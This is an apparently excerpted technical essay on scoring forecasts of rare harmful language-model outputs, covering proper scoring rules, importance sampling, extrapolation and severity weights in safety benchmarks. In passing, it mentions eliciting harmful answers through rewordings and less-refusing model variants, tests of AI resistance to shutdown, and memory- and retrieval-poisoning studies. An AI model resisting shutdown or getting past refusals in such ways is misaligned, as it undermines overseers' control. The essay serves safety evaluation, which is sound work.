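Overstated probabilities are much easier to detect than understated ones, because a run of harmless outputs is evidence against them. A forecaster who says 1 in 10,000 falls 9 nats behind A over 100,000 harmless outputs. Only harmful outputs are evidence that a forecast is too low.

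This arithmetic assumes independent outputs. If the evaluator draws 10,000 answers to each of 110 prompts and all 11 harmful answers come from one prompt, the evaluator learns a lot from them about that prompt but little about the others. When the forecast is for a distribution of prompts, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the variation between prompts.

### Why no weight makes up for missing events

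Multiplying a score by 1,000 doesn't help, because it multiplies the lead and its standard error equally. Multiplying only the penalties on harmful outputs makes the score improper, and has no effect on a sample with no harmful outputs. The evaluator can still choose among proper rules, which weight probability thresholds differently. The table shows how many outputs the better forecaster needs for an average lead of two standard errors. In the last column, the true rate is 1 in a million, so B is right.

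| Proper rule | A is right | B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2.0 million | 0.2 million |
| Log score | 1.1 million | 0.5 million |
| Rule with the Itakura–Saito weight, 1/*t*² | 0.7 million | 1.6 million |

Rules that need fewer outputs to confirm the higher forecast need more to confirm the lower one. (The smallest entries are rough, because two standard errors mean little when the expected number of events is below one.)

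There is also a limit that no proper rule can pass. Let *a* be A's advantage on a harmful output and *b* B's advantage on a harmless one. A's average lead is about *pa* − *b*, and the standard deviation is about *a*√*p*. The number of harmful outputs needed is then

4 / (1 − *r*)², where *r* = *b* / (*pa*).

If the true rate were 1 in a million, a proper rule could not put A ahead on average, so *b* must be at least 0.000001 × *a*. When the true rate is 1 in 100,000, *r* is therefore at least 0.1, and the evaluator needs at least 4/0.81, or about 5, harmful outputs. This means drawing at least about 500,000 outputs, whatever the weight.

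### Forecasters that only produce samples

Some forecasters never state a probability. For example, if the forecaster is a second language model that imitates the target model, the evaluator may see only the texts that the second model writes. The OpenAI team's forecasts from simulated replies also started from samples.

The obvious approach is to draw *n* texts from the forecaster, find the share that are harmful, and score that share as if the forecaster had stated it. Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, show that this makes squared error improper at every sample size. Chance variation in the share adds to the penalty, and the forecaster can reduce that variation by producing rare outcomes less often. For a yes/no event the extra penalty is *q*(1 − *q*)/*n*, and the best *q* works out as

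(2*np* − 1) / (2*n* − 2), or zero if *p* is below 1/(2*n*).

If the evaluator draws 1,000 texts and the true harm rate is below 1 in 2,000, a forecaster scores best by writing no harmful text.

Two samples are enough to fix this. Let X₁ and X₂ be 1 if the forecaster's first and second texts are harmful and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the target model's output. The penalty is

(X₁ − Y)(X₂ − Y).

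The two samples are independent and each averages *q*, so for a given Y the product of their differences from Y averages (*q* − Y)², which is the Brier score. The forecaster gets one penalty point if both samples differ from the outcome, and none otherwise. With a single sample, the expected penalty would be that of the absolute-difference rule from the first section, which rewards a forecast of zero for any rare event. Frongillo and colleagues prove that one sample from the forecaster is not enough for any strictly proper loss.

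The same idea gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier score for whole texts, apart from a constant. The evaluator independently samples two texts from the forecaster, adds one point if they are identical, and subtracts one for each that matches the target model's output. This avoids summing over 10⁹⁴⁰ possible texts, but two independent texts of 200 tokens will almost never match, so nearly every forecaster scores zero. The method is more useful for labels than for whole texts.

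#### Which losses samples can compute

Frongillo and colleagues show exactly which proper losses an evaluator can estimate without bias from a fixed number of samples. The expected loss must be a polynomial in the forecaster's probabilities, and the minimum number of samples is the polynomial's degree. The Brier score has degree two, so it needs only two samples from the forecaster and one output from the target model.

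No fixed number of samples can give an unbiased log score, even for a yes/no event. If a model produces a harmful text with probability *q*, the chances of zero, one and two harmful texts in two samples are (1 − *q*)², 2*q*(1 − *q*) and *q*². Any penalty based on the count has an expected value that is a weighted sum of these three terms, which is a polynomial in *q* of degree two at most. More samples allow higher degrees, but −ln *q* is not a polynomial of any degree. It grows without limit as *q* approaches zero, whereas the expected penalty cannot exceed the largest of a finite set of finite penalties.

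The result does not cover random sample sizes. The logarithm equals an infinite sum,

−ln *q* = (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)²/2 + (1 − *q*)³/3 + …,

and if the evaluator draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, it can estimate every term without bias. Frongillo and colleagues use this to construct a loss whose average is the log score. It is finite for every sample, but it is of little practical use. By the standard formulas for Poisson counts, the mean square of the loss includes terms that grow like *k*!/α^*k*, where α is the average sample size and *k* runs over all whole numbers. The variance is therefore infinite, and a few enormous penalties would dominate any average.

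The two-sample Brier score has a finite variance, but rare harm makes it extremely noisy. For forecasters A and B above, the samples affect the comparison only when a forecaster's harmful text coincides with a harmful output, or when both of a forecaster's samples are harmful. The evaluator would need about 200 billion outputs, with two new samples from each forecaster per output, whereas 2 million outputs are enough when both forecasters state their rates. Drawing one large sample from each forecaster and averaging over all its pairs would reduce this number. It is simpler to have each forecaster estimate a rate from its own samples and to score that rate. The forecaster then has to decide what rate to state when it has seen no harmful text, and an ordinary log score gives it a reason to do so honestly.

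### Drawing from a distribution where harm is more common

The evaluator can also make harmful outputs less scarce. In importance sampling, it draws outputs from a different distribution G, the proposal, in which harm is more common. It then multiplies each output's penalty by the likelihood ratio P(*x*)/G(*x*), where P is the target model's distribution. The expected penalty of a forecast Q is

sum of G(*x*) × (P(*x*)/G(*x*)) × S(Q, *x*) = sum of P(*x*) S(Q, *x*).

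This is the ordinary expected penalty, so a proper score stays proper. The likelihood ratio depends on the output, as a relevance weight does, but it doesn't change the best report. Under outcome weighting, the best report is proportional to the weight times the distribution that produced the outputs. Here the outputs come from a distribution other than P, and multiplying that distribution by the likelihood ratio gives P, whereas a relevance weight applied to outputs from P gives some other distribution.

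Suppose the proposal produces harm in 10% of its outputs and leaves the relative probabilities of texts within the harmful and harmless groups unchanged. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, each harmful output gets a weight of 0.0001 and each harmless one about 1.11. A's average lead over B is still 0.000014 nats per output, but about 106 outputs are now enough for that lead to equal two standard errors. About 11 of them are harmful, as before, so importance sampling reduces the total number of outputs the evaluator needs but not the number of harmful ones.

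Real proposals do much worse than this, because the likelihood ratio of a text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the logarithm of the ratio for a 200-token text has a variance of 8. If that logarithm is approximately normally distributed, a weighted sample is only about as informative as an equally weighted sample 3,000 times smaller. The proposal can also miss some kinds of harm. If it rarely produces a harmful answer that the target model sometimes gives, an evaluator with only one sample will usually get an estimate that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high, even though the estimates are correct on average over all possible samples.

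An evaluator who scores only harm rates doesn't have to reweight the harmless outputs. They can estimate the harm rate *p* from the weighted harmful outputs and insert the estimate into −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). This formula is linear in *p*, so an unbiased estimate of *p* gives an unbiased estimate of the expected score.

### Importance sampling on five models

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on the 313 harmful requests described in the first section. For each of five models, the table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and in 10,000 random samples.

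| Target model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request. (These counts depend on a judge, whose rare false alarms could account for some of the requests with a single harmful answer.)

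Angell and colleagues used an altered version of the target model, one that refuses less often, as their proposal. They kept it close enough to the original for the importance weights to remain manageable, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. The method requires access to the model's internals. With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the researchers put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in answer to innocuous questions, and the advantage was larger for the rarer behavior.

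They measured accuracy by the average logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the brute-force reference. This is not a proper loss, because penalizing the size of the log-ratio, like squared error of logarithms, can reward an uncertain forecaster for understating the harm rate. They compared settings of the altered model by mean squared error, which is proper but is barely affected by errors on the rarest harms.

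The comparison also left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer. This causes the same kind of bias as choosing tokens by their reference probabilities, but the bias is larger. A request with a true harm rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of staying in the comparison, and a perfect estimate for it would then look at least ten times too low. The comparison also raised estimates below 1 in a million to that value, so this floor determined the penalty for an estimate of zero. Ordinary sampling returns zero far more often than importance sampling does, so some of the measured gap between the two methods depends on the floor.

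The reference estimate is noisy even for more common harms. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand.

Drawing more outputs from one prompt reveals little about similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For 100 of these requests, they then drew 100 answers to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated harm rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. An evaluator interested in ordinary use therefore has to sample many prompts as well as many outputs.

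### Keeping the original model and copying promising answers

A newer method increases the number of harmful outputs without using an altered model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers at once and give each an equal share of a total weight of one. The target model extends them all by some number of tokens, and the method then does the following:

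1. It groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, using signals such as the model's internal activations.
2. It gives each group about the same number of places, and fills them with random copies of the group's answers, favoring those with more weight.
3. It divides the group's total weight equally among the copies.

If two promising partial answers have a combined weight of 0.002 and the method turns them into 100 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The target model then continues the copies, and the process repeats until the answers are complete. The estimated probability is the total weight of the completed answers that show the rare event.

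Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method forms its groups, though poor grouping makes it less precise. The estimate is also unbiased for any definition of the event, so an evaluator can change the definition of harm and reuse the same answers, whereas a proposal built for one kind of harm may seldom produce another. The weighted answers can also replace ordinary outputs when scoring forecasts. However, copies share their opening words, so 100 harmful answers with the same beginning are much weaker evidence than 100 independent ones.

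### Extrapolating from small tests to deployment

Some methods are meant to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict how the most dangerous prompt in a large deployment will compare with those in a small test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability of the unwanted behavior, then study how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

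Jones and colleagues' main method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln *p* for the worst prompt by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a harm rate of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method predicts about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 500, for the worst of 10,000 prompts, and 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, for the worst of 100,000. They fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test and justify it using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

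The largest experiment in "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" covered requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed without sampling, so harmful answers worded differently did not count. A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for any that contained a key term. When the highest probability was below one half in the smaller set of prompts but above it in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

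Jones and colleagues scored the forecasts by mean absolute error, on both the original scale and a base-10 logarithmic scale. For the worst prompt, their main method's logarithmic error averaged 1.7, which is a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, averaged 2.4. The main method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so its other forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In extrapolations from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten.

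The main method's forecasts fell below the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In a second experiment, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as resisting shutdown, 24% of the main method's forecasts on single questions were too low.

Neither absolute error nor absolute error in the logarithm is a proper scoring rule for a probability. A forecaster minimizes its expected absolute error by reporting the median of its beliefs, and taking logarithms doesn't change which value is the median. Suppose a forecaster thinks the harm rate of the worst prompt is 10⁻⁶ with probability 60% and 0.01 with probability 40%. Its best report under either measure is 10⁻⁶, but its probability of a harmful answer from that prompt is about 0.004, which is 4,000 times higher.

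The 34% rate of underestimation may not be a fault. Jones and colleagues treat it as a sign of bias because an unbiased method should underestimate half the time, but that standard applies to forecasts of the median. A forecaster that reports its average belief about a quantity that is occasionally very high will usually underestimate it less than half the time.

The extrapolations went at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test prompts came from the same source as the prompts they represented. Real users may behave differently, and attackers adapt to the model. Angell and colleagues made a similar prediction from their harm estimates, testing on 30% of their reworded requests and predicting the worst of the rest. Because they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, which made the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

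#### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead of sample sizes. They blend the open model Qwen 3 4B with a variant that rarely refuses, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. As the blend approaches the original model, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to estimate the original model's rate. For example, if the rate fell from 10% to 1% to 0.1% in equal steps, and the original model were two steps further on, the estimate would be 1 in 100,000.

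They started from 200 harmful requests and kept those that got no compliant answer in 100 attempts. They then tested whether the estimates could separate requests that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts from those that got none. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random request from the first group has a higher estimate than a random request from the second. Their method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling. However, their version of importance sampling drew directly from the variant that seldom refuses, without the adjustments that Angell and colleagues made to reduce the variance.

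AUROC measures only the order of the estimates. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would not change it, so it is not a strictly proper score for harm rates. The result shows that the method can find the requests most likely to fail, but not that it estimates their harm rates accurately.

Extrapolation also gives the wrong rate if the line bends before it reaches the original model, and taking more samples from the blends does not correct this error. An evaluator should not score other forecasters against an extrapolated rate, because a forecaster who assumed the same straight line would look accurate even if the line was wrong. Importance sampling and weighted ensembles can provide a reference instead, since their errors average out over repeated samples. The evaluator can then treat the extrapolated rate as another forecast and score it against that reference with a proper loss for small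 probabilities.

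## Setting weights for different kinds of harm

A developer usually tracks many kinds of harm, from insults to working instructions for making a poison. To give a forecaster one overall score, an evaluator has to decide how much a mistake about one kind counts relative to a mistake about another, and expresses this as a fixed number called a severity weight. Severity weights are easy to apply without making the score improper, but they often don't have the effect the evaluator intended.

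### Adding up weighted scores

Suppose the forecaster states a separate rate *q*₁, *q*₂, … for each category of harm, and the evaluator checks every output against every category. Let *y*₁ be 1 if the output falls in the first category and 0 otherwise, and let *v*₁ be that category's severity weight. The total penalty is

*v*₁ S(*q*₁, *y*₁) + *v*₂ S(*q*₂, *y*₂) + …

The expected total is the sum of the expected penalties, each multiplied by its weight. This holds even if the categories overlap or tend to occur together, because averages always add. Each term contains only one of the stated rates. If S is proper, the true rate for each category minimizes that category's term, so the true rates together minimize the sum. The total is strictly proper if S is strictly proper and every weight is above zero. (The evaluator has to fix the weights before the outcome, since weights that depend on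 the output reward exaggeration.)

Severity has to enter the score as a multiplier. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, state that the only changes to a score's value that keep it proper are multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. This is true of changes that must work on every proper score, but particular scores allow others. For a yes/no event, for example, changing the Brier penalty B to −ln(1 − √B) gives the log penalty, which is also proper. Most other changes make the score improper. If an evaluator squared the Brier penalty for the worst categories to make large errors count more, a forecaster who believed that the harm rate was 1 in 10,000 would get the best expected score by reporting about 4.4%.

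### The stated weight and the effective one

Severity weights matter because real forecasters make errors, and the weights determine whose errors cost more.

Take a target model that writes an insult in 1 of 1,000 outputs and a poison recipe in 1 of 1,000,000. (The numbers are illustrations.) The evaluator considers a recipe 100 times as bad as an insult and sets the weights at 100 and 1. Forecaster A states the rate of insults exactly but understates the rate of recipes tenfold, and forecaster B does the reverse. The log regret for understating a small rate *p* tenfold is about 1.4*p*, so the weighted regrets are

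A: 100 × 1.4 × 0.000001 = 0.00014
B: 1 × 1.4 × 0.001 = 0.0014.

Under the log score, the effective weight of a relative error is the severity weight multiplied by the harm rate. Suppose poison recipes are 1,000 times rarer than insults and have 100 times the severity weight. The same relative error then adds a tenth as much regret for poison recipes as for insults. Poison recipes would need 1,000 times the weight for the two errors to count equally.

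This result has a reasonable defense. If a recipe is 100 times as bad as an insult, a model that writes 1,000 insults for every recipe does ten times as much harm through its insults as through its recipes, so a tenfold error about insults misstates the total harm by more than the same error about recipes. An evaluator who finds that absurd may think that a recipe is far more than 100 times as bad, or may want the forecast for another purpose, such as learning whether a rare catastrophe is possible at all.

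An evaluator who wants relative errors to count in proportion to the severity weights can divide each weight by a rough estimate of how often that category of harm occurs. The estimate should come from earlier data, such as tests of the previous model. Dividing by the rate measured in the current test would give forecasters a reason to misreport their probabilities.

### Splitting a category in two

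Now suppose the evaluator splits poison recipes into two equally common categories, those based on household chemicals and those based on plants, and gives each the weight that the whole category had. A forecaster who understated the rate of poison recipes tenfold now understates both rates tenfold. The forecast is as good as before, but the total penalty for the error may change.

Splitting a harm category into two equal halves leaves the total regret unchanged under the log score, because each half has half the original regret. Under the Brier score, the split halves the total, because regret depends on the square of the rate and each half has a quarter of the original regret. Under Itakura–Saito loss, or any loss with weights that cancel rarity, the split doubles the total, because each half has the same regret as the original category.

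In general, if the regret for a given relative error is proportional to *p*^*k*, a category 1,000 times rarer needs 1,000^*k* times the weight to count equally. Splitting a category in half then multiplies its total regret by 2^(1 − *k*).

| Loss | *k* | Weight needed by a category 1,000 times rarer | Total after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 1,000,000 times | halved |
| Log score | 1 | 1,000 times | unchanged |
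| Shifted-power loss, α = 1.5, no cancelling weight | 0.5 | 32 times | up 41% |
| Itakura–Saito loss | 0 | equal | doubled |

(An added premium for rarity strengthens the effect. With γ = 1, the split quadruples the total.)

Choosing the categories is therefore part of choosing the weights. An evaluator with ten categories for misuse of chemistry and one for harassment gives chemistry extra weight under some of these losses and less weight under another, whatever severity weights they publish. The log score passes the test, but its result also depends on the list of categories. If a forecaster overstates the rate of one kind of recipe and understates the rate of another by the same amount, the errors cancel when both kinds share a category and appear only when that category is split. A harm that has no category has a weight of zero.

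When a benchmark weights each dataset by severity, the total weight of a severity tier also depends on how many datasets it contains. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui et al., 2025) scores eight language models for fairness on twelve datasets, with higher scores for fairer models. Each dataset gets a weight of 3 if it covers a severe use, such as medical decisions, court cases or recruitment, 2 for a moderate use, such as education or translation, and 1 for a mild use, such as news summaries or general chatbots. Six of the datasets are severe, three moderate and three mild, so the tiers count 18:6:3, or 6:2:1, instead of the stated 3:2:1. Chatbots, a mild use, count as much as translation, a moderate one, because they have two datasets and translation has one.

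The difference changes which model comes second. When the weights apply to datasets, OpenAI's o4-mini comes second with a score of 58.5, ahead of GPT-4.1-mini with 57.9. If we first average the published scores within each tier and then weight the tiers 3:2:1, GPT-4.1-mini comes second with 57.5, and o4-mini drops to 55.8.

### Weights from a rubric

The most common way to set weights is to define several levels of harm and assign a number to each. In HALF, severe uses are those where bias can do irreversible physical, legal or psychological harm, moderate uses are those where disadvantages build up over time, and mild uses mainly affect users' perceptions or satisfaction. The definitions justify the order of the levels, but they don't justify weighting severe bias three times as heavily as mild bias rather than thirty times. Mekky and colleagues call the weights value judgments, expect hospitals,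 schools and regulators to disagree about them, and tell users to choose their own.

They also report that weighting moved GPT-4.1 from second place to fourth, but this is doubtful because they give its unweighted score as 60.3, while the twelve dataset scores they publish for it average about 49. On those scores, it comes fifth with or without the weights.

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed rubric for 2,400 dangerous scientific questions. It rates each question by how strictly international rules control the substance or technique involved, from unregulated to the strictest category, which includes nerve agents. It also rates the question's intent, from defensive to open weaponization. A fixed table turns the two ratings into a hazard level from 1 to 5. For example, a defensive question is always level 1, while a question about weaponizing a substance or technique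 is level 3 if the item is unregulated and level 5 if it is under one of the two strictest tiers of control.

Three language models assigned the levels by majority vote. On a sample of 360 questions, their levels matched those of human experts exactly 91% of the time and were never off by more than one level. Models that assign severity have their own biases, but this agreement is good evidence that different raters can apply the rubric in the same way, though not that the weights are the right size. The weights enter at the next step. If the target model answers the question, Li and colleagues multiply the question's hazard level by a number between ¼ and 1 that reflects how usable the answer is and how much it adds to public knowledge.

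#### Levels are not amounts

Multiplying by the harm level treats a ranking as a scale of amounts. Level 5 is worse than level 2, but the rubric does not establish that it is two and a half times as bad. Under SciHazard's formula, three level-2 answers on getting more out of an unregulated substance score 6, while one equally usable level-5 answer on weaponizing a nerve agent scores 5. If the levels had the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, their order would be the same, but the level-5 answer would count over 300 times as much as the three level-2 answers together.

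Averaging ordinal scores causes a further problem. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to rate the harm behind requests from 0 to 10, where 1 to 3 means minor and reversible, 4 to 6 irreversible but not lethal, and 7 to 10 lethal or catastrophic. One of its measures is the average severity of a model's harmful responses. On this scale, a lethal harm rated 7 counts less than two irreversible injuries rated 4. And because the average leaves out harmless responses, a model can improve its score by giving additional, less severe harmful responses. Ten harmful responses rated 8 have an average of 8, but adding ninety rated 2 lowers it to 2.6. The paper also reports how often each model's responses are harmful, and the average severity is meaningful only alongside that rate.

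*SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* describes a benchmark for the security of code written by language models, with weights of 1, 2 and 4 for medium, high and critical severity. Doubling the weight at each step may be closer to what people mean by these labels than adding one, but it needs just as much justification.

### How the ratio decides between two systems

The choice of ratio is easiest to see in a comparison of conduct, where the evaluator multiplies rates of harm by severity weights and adds them up. Suppose that, per million outputs, system A produces 60 mild and 5 severe harms, and system B produces 20 mild and 15 severe ones. If a severe harm counts for as much as *w* mild ones, the totals are

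A: 60 + 5*w*
B: 20 + 15*w*.

A and B are equal when a severe harm counts for as much as four mild ones (*w* = 4). B is better at lower values of *w*, and A is better at higher ones. The table compares them using the ratio of the highest to the lowest weight in each of four published schemes, including the medical benchmark NOHARM.

| Scheme | Highest weight ÷ lowest | Total for A | Total for B | Better system |
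|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALF | 3 | 75 | 65 | B |
| SecCodeBench-V2 | 4 | 80 | 80 | tie |
| SciHazard | 5 | 85 | 95 | A |
| NOHARM | 24 | 180 | 380 | A |

The table shows that the ratios in current use differ enough to give opposite answers. But these schemes define their levels differently, so their creators might still agree about A and B.

A high ratio also makes the comparison depend on fewer events. If the rates come from a million outputs of each system, the difference of 200 at a ratio of 24 is less than two standard errors. The standard error is about √(80 + 24² × 20) ≈ 108, and almost all of it comes from the 20 severe harms. At a ratio of 3, the difference of 10 is smaller than its standard error of 16.

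### A stable ranking

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice that language models and clinical search tools give on 100 medical cases and variants of them. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for how appropriate it was and how much harm a wrong choice could do. The harm ratings determine whether an error counts as mild, moderate or severe, and these tiers have weights of 1, 8 and 24, which were found through a search.

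The physicians chose the tiers, and Wu and colleagues set the weights by trying a grid of possible values and comparing the ranking of models at each point with the rankings at neighboring points. They measured agreement by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, and chose the lowest weights for which tau reached 0.95. At a tau of 0.95, moving to a neighboring point reverses the order of about one pair of models in 40.

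This is a good reason to think that the published ranking doesn't depend on the exact choice of 24 over, say, 20, but not that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In the example above, A is ahead at every ratio above 4, so 24 is a very stable choice. But B is ahead at every ratio below 4, so a ratio of 2 is also stable and gives the opposite result. Choosing a ratio for its stability rules out those near 4, where a small difference in values would change the ranking. Very high weights will usually pass the test too, because severe errors then determine the ranking almost entirely.

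The rules for assigning tiers also affect the weights. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise drops a tier. If two physicians call an error severe and the third calls it moderate, the third rating cuts the error's weight by two thirds, from 24 to 8. Wu and colleagues adopted the rule because ratings of severe harm are noisy, and it keeps one physician's opinion from tripling an error's weight.

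### Weights from decisions and their costs

If the developer will use the forecast for a known decision, the weights can come from the costs of that decision. Suppose human review costs $0.01 per output and catches every harmful one, while a harmful output that gets through costs $10,000. Review is then worth its cost if the harm rate is above 1 in a million. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 but the forecast is 1 in 10 million, the developer will skip the review. Skipping it saves $0.01 per output but loses an expected $0.10, so the regret is $0.09 per output.

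If each harm in a category costs only $100, review saves money when the rate is above 1 in 10,000. The same true rate of 1 in 100,000 and forecast of 1 in 10 million are now both below the threshold, so the forecast leads to the right decision, which is to skip review, and there is no regret. Severity needs no separate weight because the cost already includes it, and the evaluator can add up the dollars across categories.

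Shahroudi and colleagues point out that the loss from choosing the best decision according to a forecast is itself a proper score for that forecast. It isn't strictly proper when there are only a few options, because all forecasts that lead to the same decision get the same score.

A real decision with real costs provides the best justification for a set of weights, but it doesn't determine what the costs should be. The figure of $10,000 is itself a severity weight in different units, and choosing that figure is the hard part for a death or a terrorist attack. A developer's own costs, such as legal fees and lost customers, may also be much smaller than the harm to other people. Weights that suit a decision about review may be wrong for deciding whether to release the model.

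### Learning the weights from results

Sometimes nobody can specify how bad each error would be, but there are records of how decisions based on earlier forecasts turned out. Shahroudi and colleagues use such records to train a neural network that chooses the weighting of a proper score, so that forecasts score well when they led to good decisions. The network can choose only weightings that keep the score proper. Their method is for forecasts of a single number, such as how many umbrellas a shop will sell, and the score might be trained to match the shop's profit.

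Rescaling can't always make two scores match perfectly. For example, when a forecast spreads probability evenly between 0 and 1, the log score gives the same penalty whatever the outcome, while the penalty from the continuous ranked probability score varies with the outcome. No change of scale can therefore turn the first score into the second.

Severity weights for categories of harm could similarly be chosen so that past scores best predict the losses after release. This is appealing because the weights would reflect actual consequences. But there are almost no records of rare harms, so the fitted weight for the worst harms would depend mostly on the method's assumptions.

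Learned weights also leave out any harm the developer didn't measure. If the developer recorded only user complaints, a poison recipe that pleased the user would not affect the weights, even if it killed someone else.

### Asking people

An evaluator could also ask people directly how many mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. They could be doctors or security specialists, who know more about the consequences, or members of the public, who would suffer them. Of the schemes above, NOHARM comes closest to this approach, but its physicians only sorted errors into tiers and never compared one severe error with a number of mild ones.

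The design of the questions would matter, because people seem to agree more about the parts of a harm than about its total. Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate the same 173 responses on how usable each was and how much it added to public knowledge, and then give each a single overall score for harmfulness. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.81 and 0.77 on the separate questions but only 0.57 on the overall score. Li and colleagues also report agreement of 0.83 on a composite of the separate ratings, but their formula multiplies each rater's answers by the same hazard level, which probably accounts for some of the agreement.

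A survey on how to weigh different harms would show what people value and how much they disagree, but not that the median answer is right. Specialists have no more authority than anyone else on how to weigh many small injuries against one death.

Any single weight per category also averages over the people harmed. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a model rated the safety of health and financial advice from three language models on a scale from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, it rated the advice about 5 (safe). When it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with low income, heavy debts and little support, it rated the same advice about 3 (somewhat unsafe). For users with low vulnerability, the rating stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The exact numbers depend on the rating model and its instructions, and Kempermann and colleagues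 did not validate this setup against human ratings on a large scale. But the pattern was the same for all three language models and both topics.

An evaluator can create separate categories for harms to vulnerable users and give them higher weights. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking risks from records of AI incidents, takes a related approach, ordering harms by how serious they are for different groups. But like any other split, separating categories by user changes the effective weights under most losses, even before the evaluator raises the stated ones.

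### Scales that already include likelihood

Some scales combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe one that OpenAI uses to grade unsafe responses:

- Negligible: the worst case is mild, or harm is extremely unlikely.
- Low: the worst case is moderate and unlikely.
- Moderate: the worst case is moderate, with a likelihood that is more than trivial.
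- High: the worst case is severe, or moderate or severe harm is very likely.

Likelihood here means the chance that a harmful response leads to harm in the real world, whereas the harm rate is the chance that the model writes such a response. The expected harm per output is the harm rate, times the likelihood, times the amount of harm if harm occurs.

Evaluators can count one of these probabilities twice. Suppose a poison recipe would do 1,000 units of harm if someone used it, and 1% of such recipes get used, so the expected harm per recipe is 10 units. If a grader has already lowered the recipe's severity level to 10 units because few people would use it, and the evaluator then multiplies the weight for that level by 1%, the result is 0.1 units, which is a hundred times too low. Graders also cause double counting if they lower a response's level because such requests are rare, since the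 harm rate already reflects that. Evaluators should ask graders to rate the harm that would follow if someone acted on the response, and separately estimate the chance that someone would.

Levels that combine severity and likelihood also hide the cases that matter most for rare harms. In Yuan and colleagues' summary of the scale, a response that could cause a catastrophe but is extremely unlikely to do so fits the definitions of both "negligible" and "high", so two graders could correctly apply the definitions and still put it at opposite ends of the scale.

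Yuan and colleagues avoid the problem of adding ordinal numbers by reporting the share of unsafe responses at each level of harm. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking were at the moderate or high level, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. Those shares leave out how often each model was unsafe, so they have the same limitation as an average over harmful responses. The paper also reports safety rates, and GPT-5 Thinking did substantially better on those too.

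### Reporting a range of weights

Since no method can establish the right weights, an evaluator should show how much the result depends on them. The easiest way is to publish weighted and unweighted results together, as *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* does. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026), a study of how ordinary conversations can corrupt the stored memory of AI agents, calculates its harm score under four sets of weights: 1:1:1, 3:2:1, 4:2:1 and the reversed 1:2:3. The scores were highest with 4:2:1 and lowest with equal weights. Changes in the order of the models are more informative than changes in the level of a score, because raising a weight can increase every model's score without changing how the models compare.

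It also helps to report how much the weights could have changed the result. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) gives errors on life-safety questions three times the weight of errors on general ones. Over 97 test runs, the weights changed the error rate by about 4%, and could have changed it by at most about 17%. Weights as close together as 3:2:1 couldn't have moved the result very far, so the 4% change doesn't show that errors were spread evenly over the levels of severity.

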